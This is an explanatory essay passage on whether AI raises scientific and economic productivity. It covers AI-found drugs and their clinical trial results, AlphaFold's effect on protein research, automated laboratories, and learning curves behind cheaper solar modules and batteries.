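In later work, Scannell puts more weight on a different cause. Researchers choose drugs by testing them in models of a disease, such as cells in a dish or mice with tumours. Scannell and Bosley define a model's predictive validity as the correlation, ρ, between how well drug candidates do in the model and how well they do in people. If ρ is 1, the model ranks the candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, the ranking is no better than chance.

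A simplified version of their calculation shows why ρ matters so much. Suppose a laboratory tests n candidates and develops the one with the highest score. Assume that scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations above the average candidate. Then

expected benefit of the chosen drug = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the highest score we would expect among n candidates. This number grows very slowly. It is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

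With ρ = 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates gives an expected benefit of 1.62, and testing 10,000 raises it to 1.93. Testing only 1,000 with ρ = 0.6 gives 1.94, so using a model that is slightly better at predicting results in patients helps as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Raising ρ to 0.7 helps as much as testing about two hundred times as many. In Scannell and Bosley's full model, too, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

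Around 1930, researchers looking for antibiotics tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against single bacterial proteins and found less, according to Scannell, Bosley and colleagues in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Testing on infected mice is slow and expensive, but an infected mouse resembles an infected person much more than a purified protein does. For hepatitis C, developing drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until researchers got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells, which gave them a useful test.

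Good models also tend to fall out of use. Companies use them to find drugs that work, the drugs become cheap generics, and companies lose interest in the disease. Poor models yield few good drugs, so the disease stays profitable to work on and companies keep using the models.

AI can raise n by designing more molecules, which helps only a little, or raise ρ by predicting how patients will respond. Raising ρ could help a great deal, but it requires suitable data. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery: Where are we today?*, Bender (2021) described a model of which molecules act on which proteins, trained on about 200 million data points. There are far fewer results on safety and benefit in patients, and they depend on dose, age, other drugs and much else. Szalay adds that researchers can often dose a patient only once under the same conditions, because a tumour has usually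 changed by the next visit.

Better data would have to come from better models, and companies have a weak incentive to build them. If a new model leads one company to a promising target, competitors can read about the early trials and pursue the same target without paying for the model, though they can't copy a patented molecule. For these reasons, Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. The forecast dates from 2023, before AI systems could do sustained research on their own, but it rests on a shortage of patient data that better reasoning alone can't fix.

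### How AI-found drugs have done

The most informative count of AI-found drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who found that more than 100 companies built around AI had brought 75 compounds into human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results. The count stops at the end of 2023, yet *Redefining drug discovery*, a review from October 2026, still relies on it.

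| | AI-found drugs | Paul's model | Wong, Siah and Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 success | 88% (21 of 24) | 54% | 66% |
| Phase 2 success | 40% (4 of 10) | 34% | 49% |

Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the figures as a sign that AI designs molecules with suitable drug properties but does not yet reduce the risk that acting on the target won't help patients. This is what Scannell would predict. However, with only 4 successes in 10 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so the data can't show whether AI has already achieved the 50 percent scenario.

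Bender and others object to the Phase 1 result because most of these programmes use well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements. If the 88 percent figure did hold up, that change alone would cut the cost of a new drug by 18 percent in Paul's model, to about $717 million.

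Several well-known AI-found drugs have not proved effective. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a review of clinical failures, reports that Recursion found limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme when a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. A better molecule would not have helped, because the problem was the target.

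### Rentosertib

The most advanced success is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's AI systems picked the protein TNIK as the target and designed a molecule to block it. This took about 18 months, compared with the typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation* (2026).

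An early Phase 2 trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference may partly be luck.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that the Phase 3 trial had begun. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* that the trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat each for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines.

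Human trials of rentosertib began in 2021, so it took about five years to reach Phase 3, compared with four in Paul's model. If Phase 3 succeeds, and the trial and review take as long as they do in the model, approval will come in about 2030. AI saved about three years at the start, which matters a great deal to people with this disease, but so far it has not visibly shortened any later stage.

### Choosing better targets

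Optimists can reply that AI should save the most money by choosing better drug targets, because companies usually discover that a target is wrong only in Phase 2 or 3, after paying for all the earlier work. This would also weaken the third premise of the bottleneck argument, since reasoning would replace many of the trials that now fail.

There is good evidence that target choice makes a large difference. Some gene variants make a protein more or less active from birth, providing a kind of natural experiment on the target. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs with genetic support of this kind were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as drugs without it. Drug Target Review (2025) credits the companies Vertex and Regeneron with choosing diseases on this basis.

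Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, show how a higher success rate can lower costs. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause. *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* puts the chance of getting through trials at 33 percent for orphan drugs and 10 percent for others. An orphan drug costs more to test on average, because more of them reach the later phases, but the trial cost per approved drug is $166 million for orphan drugs and $291 million for others. Regulators may also accept smaller trials for rare diseases, so a better understanding of the biology doesn't explain the whole difference.

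An AI that could search genetic databases and decades of failed trials might find many more targets of this quality. The gain would be largest for common diseases such as Alzheimer's or depression, but these are also harder because hundreds of genes may each contribute a little. If AI only makes candidates cheaper, companies may simply send more weak ones into trials. About 1,500 cancer compounds were already in human trials in 2018, and according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered the models used to choose them inadequate.

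### Shorter trials

Trials can also be shortened. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine less than 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were known, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. It also helped that infections were common and the vaccine worked very well. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine had about 44,000 participants, but its final analysis used only 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group.

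Better drugs can therefore make trials shorter. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each, where δ is the average effect of the drug and σ is the natural variation between patients. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. Amodei makes this point too, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Safety is harder to speed up this way because, as with driverless cars, rare harms show up only in large numbers. For a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to be 95 percent sure of seeing a case.

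Trials can also use an earlier sign of benefit. Rentosertib's trial measures lung capacity instead of deaths. Counting deaths would take longer or require many more patients. But an early sign can be misleading. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although the evidence that it slowed the disease was disputed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024.

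Other reforms change how trials and drug reviews are organized. During the pandemic, the British RECOVERY trial enrolled patients in ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork and tested several treatments at once. Within about three months it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. In 2025 the FDA started a voucher scheme under which it aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve.

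If such changes halved the eight years of trials and review, a new drug would take 9.5 years instead of 13.5. If AI also made the earlier work instant, it would take four years, more than three times as fast as in Paul's model. Each reform matters more as AI speeds up the early work, because trials then take up a larger share of the remaining time. However, most of the reforms depend on governments and hospitals, and the pandemic showed what they can do only when the disease was urgent and results came within weeks. A drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would still need years of follow-up, unless researchers find a reliable early sign that it works.

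## Has AI raised the output of research in laboratory sciences?

No new medicine would have reached patients yet even if AI had already transformed the early stages of drug research, but evidence about laboratory work is available sooner. The broadest source is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. It combines about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini model, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK.

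The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. Someone who does 40 hours of work in 33 can do about 21 percent more in a full week. But users also have to check AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. If the 7 hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it can do about 15 percent more work.

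In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Both results fit the bottleneck argument, but only about a quarter of the scientists named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, or nearly a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A backlog can also grow while testing speeds up, if new hypotheses arrive faster still. The survey didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses.

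These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the tools. Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People can also badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but nobody timed the scientists in Google's survey, so their estimates may also be wrong. To find out whether AI has raised their output, we need to count what they produced.

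### What AlphaFold replaced

The best-studied case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structural biologists usually find the shape by growing crystals of the protein and recording how they scatter X-rays. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that one structure can take months or years and cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

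AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Since 1994, research groups have competed in a contest called CASP to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. A prediction that scores about 90 out of 100 is considered as accurate as an experimental measurement. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drug-like molecules and other partners.

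Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited structures for about 130,000 different proteins in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that AlphaFold learned from. At $100,000 each, those experiments would have cost about $13 billion. AlphaFold also compares the same protein across many species. Two amino acids that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

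Protein structures are expensive to measure, but within about a year AlphaFold made them almost free to predict for nearly every known protein. This makes it a good test of the bottleneck argument's third premise, that reasoning can't cheaply replace the remaining steps. If prediction could fully replace measurement, laboratories should have stopped measuring the structures that AlphaFold predicts well.

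### Did laboratories do fewer experiments?

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the protein structures that laboratories determined by experiment and deposited each quarter from 2017 to early 2024, and found almost no change after AlphaFold's release. Laboratories kept starting new projects, and leading journals kept publishing the results at a similar rate.

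One reason is that the predictions are incomplete and sometimes wrong. When researchers compared about 100 predicted structures with measured ones, roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug binds to them. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that researchers still struggle to predict these changes. Habit may also play a part, as Hill and Stein point out that experts may keep doing the experiments they trained for after those experiments stop being useful.

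AlphaFold made many experiments easier. An X-ray pattern contains only part of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, so researchers often start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the pattern. Before 2021, they used this shortcut much less often for proteins that had no similar protein of known structure. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the structures in this group that used the shortcut and listed a starting model. The gap in how often researchers used the shortcut for proteins with and without a similar known structure fell from about 40 percentage points to under 10.

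Mohnen and Gans studied which experiments laboratories chose. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence, and compared how deposits for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after 2021. They controlled for differences such as a protein's length and how much attention it had already received. The table shows the estimated change for a fully predicted protein relative to one with no usable prediction.

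| Kind of structure deposited | Relative change after AlphaFold |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein | +41% |
| Proteins bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| Structures with a new kind of fold | −62% |

Few proteins have no usable prediction, so these figures extrapolate beyond most of the data. The difference in all deposits between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins is only 14 percent. The figures are also relative, so they don't conflict with Hill and Stein's flat total. In the raw counts, deposits rose most for poorly predicted proteins, because better electron microscopes had made it practical to study large and difficult ones.

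The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase after AlphaFold arrived. Mohnen and Gans estimate that it fell by 31 percent, but they also found a decline when they ran the same test as if AlphaFold had arrived in 2016. Part of the fall therefore has another cause, perhaps that laboratories had already solved the easiest proteins.

Where laboratories skipped determining a protein's first experimental structure because AlphaFold's prediction was good enough, AlphaFold saved them an experiment. But unfamiliar structures are also training data for later systems, and a laboratory that chooses projects for their immediate value has little reason to determine them.

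By contrast, Hill and Stein report that a third study of the same archive, by Jerry Qian (2026), found that structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts best, especially those that few other researchers need. Hill and Stein's own study found hardly any such movement overall, with the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories solved falling by about one point out of 100. Mohnen and Gans suggest that the results differ because prediction mainly replaces experiments for some techniques and proteins and mainly assists them for others. Together, the studies support a mixed version of the third premise, in which prediction replaces some measurements and increases demand for others.

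Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures than others in structural biology. Since the total number of structures submitted hardly changed, either the others submitted fewer or the adopters would have submitted more anyway. Matching researchers on their earlier careers makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Google DeepMind supported the study. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, says Ampudia Vicente and Richardson kept control of the method.

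### Did biologists learn more?

Most people who use protein structures don't measure them, so AlphaFold's main benefit could appear outside the field that does. For years the biochemist Andrea Pauli had tried to understand how a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form the complex that the egg protein binds. The team tested the idea with experiments and published the result in 2024.

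To see how common such cases are, Hill and Stein compared two groups within a set of about 547,000 proteins. The 8 percent with a measured structure gained little from AlphaFold, while the other 92 percent had a predicted structure for the first time. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold. After 2021, the number of research papers on the second group, excluding those that reported structures, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the first. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40 percent.

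This is good evidence that the direction of research changed, but it doesn't show whether biologists produced more research in total. A relative gain of 16 to 25 percent could come entirely from biologists switching from one protein to another. The number of papers in the data fell after 2021, by about 39 percent for proteins with measured structures and by 23 to 29 percent for the others, though part of that fall probably reflects the time curators take to add new papers to the database.

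AlphaFold's share of the change is also uncertain. An increase of that size means that between one in seven and one in five papers on the newly predicted proteins would not otherwise have been about them. Yet by 2024 only about 2 percent of all the papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold publications. The rate was about 50 percent higher for proteins without measured structures than for those with them. AlphaFold could account for the whole change only if most of the papers it influenced didn't cite it. Hill and Stein think many users leave out the citation, and a biologist may also follow a lead that someone else found with AlphaFold.

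The effect on individual output looks small. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold published 2.5 percent more papers and laboratories 5.1 percent more, gains similar to those from other recent advances in the field. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to use AlphaFold successfully, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened.

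Some laboratories needed new staff before they could respond to advances in AI. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* examines academic groups that were competing in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, when the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018. Groups led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists, while groups led by generalists shrank and hired people with broader skills. This comparison doesn't show whether either group later produced more papers or inventions.

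### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Across science as a whole, the difference between AI users and others looks far larger. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

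AI use probably explains only part of the threefold difference in publications, because ambitious scientists with large teams, plenty of data and good funding are more likely to take up a new method and would publish more without it. The AlphaFold study found a difference of 2.5 percent when it compared researchers with similar earlier careers. AI in general may have a larger effect than this one tool, but a threefold effect seems very unlikely.

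Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics. On a map that places similar topics close together, these papers covered 4.63 percent less area than papers that didn't use AI. Researchers building on the AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. This could be because AI works best on questions with plenty of existing data, so scientists who use it gather around those questions. In the Google survey, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it made research agendas broader and more ambitious.

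Language models can also raise the number of papers simply by helping people write. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimates that biologists who began using them to write posted about 50 percent more papers on the preprint site bioRxiv. A scientist could produce that increase by writing up three old experiments instead of two, without running a new one. Publishing results lets other people use them, but to judge output in laboratory fields we need to know how many claims survived a test.

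### Predicted crystals and real ones

In materials science, AI has predicted far more materials than laboratories have tested. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 381,000 that should be stable. A crystal is stable if no other arrangement or mixture of the same elements has lower energy. GNoME used a neural network to estimate the energy of each candidate, checked the promising ones with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, and used the results to train the network further.

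Like a search for proofs, the whole procedure runs on computers. But the stability calculation applies at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the crystal or what it could be used for. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which suggests many of the predictions are sound. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

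The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was built to test such predictions. Software chooses a recipe, and robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces and record how the products scatter X-rays. The software then identifies what has formed and, if the attempt failed, proposes another recipe. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

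Other chemists disputed the result. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the products and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the predicted crystals had two metals arranged in a fixed pattern. In a real sample, the metals can be mixed at random over the same positions, and this disordered version was often already known. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software hadn't reliably told them apart.

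The A-Lab's leaders defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully. The robots had made real powders without human help. The weak step was identifying the powders, which needed better analysis or measurements, so faster furnaces wouldn't have helped. A laboratory that runs more experiments can also produce more mistaken discoveries unless it checks the additional results properly.

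### How much can automated laboratories do?

Automated laboratories are a test of the bottleneck argument's fourth premise, that the remaining steps won't become much faster soon. Results from newer systems have been disputed less than the A-Lab's, mostly because these systems measured something simpler than whether a material is new.

| System | What it tested | Number of tests | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
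| A-Lab, 2023 | Recipes for inorganic powders | About 355 in 17 days | About 21 a day |
| CRESt at MIT, 2025 | Fuel-cell catalysts | 3,500 in three months | About 40 a day |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026 | Mixtures for making a protein | More than 36,000 in six rounds | About 6,000 a round |

The CRESt system combines language models, robots and a method for choosing the next experiment from earlier results. It explored more than 900 combinations of elements and found a catalyst that delivers 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium in one kind of fuel cell. The system monitored experiments through cameras and suggested corrections, but people still did most of the debugging.

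In the third project, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. Over six rounds of experiments, the cost fell 40 percent, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. People still prepared and loaded the materials and improved the laboratory's procedures. The result is for one fluorescent protein that researchers often use for tests, so the saving may be smaller for other proteins.

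These projects show that automated laboratories can find useful improvements, but not how much faster they are than people. Neither CRESt nor the Ginkgo project had a second team working on the same problem with the same robots but without AI. Some of the saving at Ginkgo may have come from testing 36,000 mixtures, which an older search program could also have chosen, and some from GPT-5's reading of the scientific literature. If the gains came mainly from the robots, progress would still be limited by how many robots a field can afford.

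Better equipment can speed up experiments further. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous stream of liquid. Earlier versions measured each reaction only after it had finished. The new one changes the ingredients as they flow and takes a measurement every half second, so it produced at least ten times as much data in the same time and used less material.

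These tests are all small, repetitive and quick, so they suit robots well. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. He added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. For now, the fourth premise holds better in animal biology than in the chemistry of small liquid samples.

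### From papers to products

One of the first steps in developing a drug that targets a protein is to test which small molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein used a public database of these tests to see whether drug researchers, like biologists, had turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted for the first time. They found no detectable increase in testing of these proteins relative to others in the first three years.

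That estimate is very imprecise, as the data are consistent with anything from a 22 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. The comparison would also miss any benefit that AlphaFold brought equally to proteins with measured structures. Mohnen and Gans found signs that companies were interested in those proteins. They estimate that the number of further structures industrial laboratories determined for already solved proteins rose about 3.5-fold, though from a very low base.

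Hill and Stein suggest that to start a drug programme, researchers need evidence that a protein is involved in a disease as well as its structure. Getting that evidence takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers on how the proteins with newly predicted structures relate to disease increased sharply by 2024 relative to the comparison group, so drug research may follow.

Citations show some connection between AlphaFold and inventions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite papers and researchers that built on AlphaFold than other work in structural biology. Other recent advances in the field had a similar advantage. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, but there was no such increase for the researchers. We can't tell from a citation whether an invention needed AlphaFold or will ever be sold.

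A patent may cover an invention that has not been tested. A study in *Science*, described in IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), compared drug patents from companies built around AI with those of other companies. Experiments on how the body absorbs and processes the drug and whether it is toxic appeared in 12 percent of the AI patents and 26 percent of the others, while 1 percent of the AI patents described a specific formulation, compared with 14 percent of the others. The researchers worry that these early claims will discourage other companies from working on the same molecules, which could reduce the number of new medicines.

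In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a widely discussed paper on AI's effect on research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student had posted in November 2024, seemed to trace that effect from discoveries to products. It described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly chosen groups, and reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations.

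The numbers are therefore worthless as evidence. The described design would still be right for a real company, because random timing deals with the selection problem in Hao and colleagues' data, and following the same scientists for long enough would show how many discoveries end in a product. None of the AlphaFold studies does this, and nobody could have finished such a study for medicines yet. If a company had chosen a protein from AlphaFold's first release in July 2021 and started looking for a drug that month, approval would come around the start of 2035 on the 13.5-year timetable in Paul's model.

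## Why must an invention that works still be made cheap, and how is that done?

A product that works raises output only to the extent that people use it. Suppose a new machine halves the cost of a task that makes up 2 percent of all costs in an economy. The economy saves 0.01 percent of its costs if the machine does 1 percent of that work, and 1 percent if it does all of it. How much of the work an equally good machine does usually depends mainly on its price.

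Solar power is an example. Bell Laboratories built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and for years the main buyers were satellite makers, who had few other ways to get power in orbit. In 2001 a solar module, the finished panel, still cost about $4 to make for each watt it could produce, and solar supplied roughly 0.01 percent of the world's electricity. The cells still turned light into electricity in the same way in 2024, but modules sold for little more than 10 cents a watt on the world market, and solar's share had reached about 7 percent.

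### How long does a tenfold fall in cost take?

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law. As a formula,

cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here X is the total number of units ever made, and C₀ is the cost when that total was X₀. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) cite a fall of about 20 percent in the cost of solar modules with each doubling since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32.

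At that rate, n doublings bring the cost down to 0.8^n of its starting level. A tenfold reduction requires 0.8^n = 0.1, so n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.8 = 10.3. Total output must therefore grow to 2^10.3, or about 1,280, times its starting level. If it doubles every two years, this takes about 21 years. The table shows how much these results depend on the fall in cost per doubling.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed for a tenfold fall | Final total output, relative to the start | Years, at two years per doubling |
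|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 21.9 | 3.8 million | 44 |
| 20 percent | 10.3 | 1,280 | 21 |
| 30 percent | 6.5 | 88 | 13 |

AI could shorten these times. If better theory halved the cost of the first version, an industry whose costs fall 20 percent per doubling would start 3.1 doublings further along and save about six years. If better engineering instead raised that rate to 30 percent, the industry would save about eight years.

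Neither improvement helps much if output stops growing. An industry that has made the same amount every year for twenty years needs another twenty years to double its total output. A new product also needs someone to buy the first, expensive units. Satellite builders bought early solar cells, but many inventions have no such customer.

### Does making more of something lower its cost?

A learning curve is a correlation between total output and cost, and falling cost could be causing the rise in output. When a product gets cheaper for some other reason, people buy more of it, so total output rises as cost falls even if nobody learns anything from production.

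In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the early years of a technology's record and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law produced the best forecasts. A generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, did almost as well.

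The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows at a steady rate too. If cost falls at a continuous rate m per year and total output grows at a rate g, the data also fit Wright's law exactly, with b = m/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in most cases the two laws were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. But if a government triples its orders for solar panels, Wright's law implies that the panels will get cheaper sooner, while Moore's law implies that the orders will have no effect on their cost.

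The Second World War provides a better test, because the fighting determined how many weapons the US government ordered, and price mattered much less. Orders also rose steeply and then fell, so total output no longer grew at a steady rate. For example, Ford's production of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.

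In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used three wartime datasets to separate the effect of total output on costs from a steady trend over time. The last column of the table converts their estimates into the fall in costs per doubling of total output, after removing the time trend.

| Wartime data | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Fall per doubling of total output |
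|---|---|---|
| Labour needed for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 33 percent | 14 percent |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 60 percent | 4 percent |
| Contract prices | 54 percent | 7 percent |

Production therefore seems to lower costs, but a simple learning curve overstates its effect. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. "Experience" here includes any research or new equipment that came with higher production, because the data can't separate these from practice on the factory floor. The effect of experience also varied widely between products.

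The time trend covers improvements from elsewhere, such as knowledge that spreads from other industries. These add to the gains from production experience, so outside knowledge could still lower costs even if learning from production were slow. The bottleneck argument relies on Amdahl's law, in which a slow step limits the whole project, so it may understate how much AI could help lower costs.

Suppose half of the fall in the 21-year example comes from outside knowledge. If AI doubled the speed of that half, costs would fall 1.5 times as fast and the tenfold reduction would take about 14 years. If AI made that half ten times as fast, the reduction would take less than four years. But this calculation overstates AI's effect, since engineers still have to install each improvement in a working factory and check that it helps.

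### What made solar panels and batteries cheaper?

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a solar module, with terms for its efficiency, its silicon content, material prices, production yield and factory size. They filled in the values for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Over those 32 years the cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. They calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall, then judged what had caused each change.

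*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to lithium-ion cells. Their cost per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity fell from about $810 in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

| Cause | Share of the fall, solar modules | Share of the fall, lithium-ion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59 percent | 54 percent |
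| Larger scale | 22 percent | 30 percent |
| Factory practice | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Other | 12 percent | 14 percent |

Research here means work that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Scale includes buying materials in bulk as well as building larger factories. Factory practice covers only small improvements from routine production, which partly explains its low share.

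Solar modules converted 8 percent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2 percent in 2012. This gain in efficiency nearly halved every cost per watt and accounts for 23 percent of the total fall in cost. Savings on materials account for about half of the fall. Manufacturers cut thinner slices of silicon, wasted less of it and paid less per kilogram. They also spent less on glass, metal pastes and other materials. The share of production that was usable rose from 75 to 95 percent.

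Cheaper materials account for 39 percent of the fall in battery costs, and increases in how much charge a cell of the same size can hold account for 38 percent. The materials figure overlaps with the causes in the table, since research and bulk buying both made materials cheaper. Ziegler and colleagues attribute more than 90 percent of the research share to chemistry and materials science. Much of the investment in research came after the batteries were on sale, according to MIT News, and the improvements came from many people working on different parts of the problem.

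Research is the largest cause in both cases, which may be promising for AI, but the causes multiply one another's effects, which limits what any one of them can achieve alone. If we put the solar figures back into the cost equation, a module in 2012 would have cost about $4.50 per watt with only the changes that Kavlak and colleagues credit to research, and about $6.50 with only the other changes.

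An AI that had supplied all of this research in 1980 would therefore have brought modules down to roughly what they cost in 2001, when hardly anyone used solar power. But cheaper modules would probably have attracted more buyers, so the savings from scale would also have come sooner.

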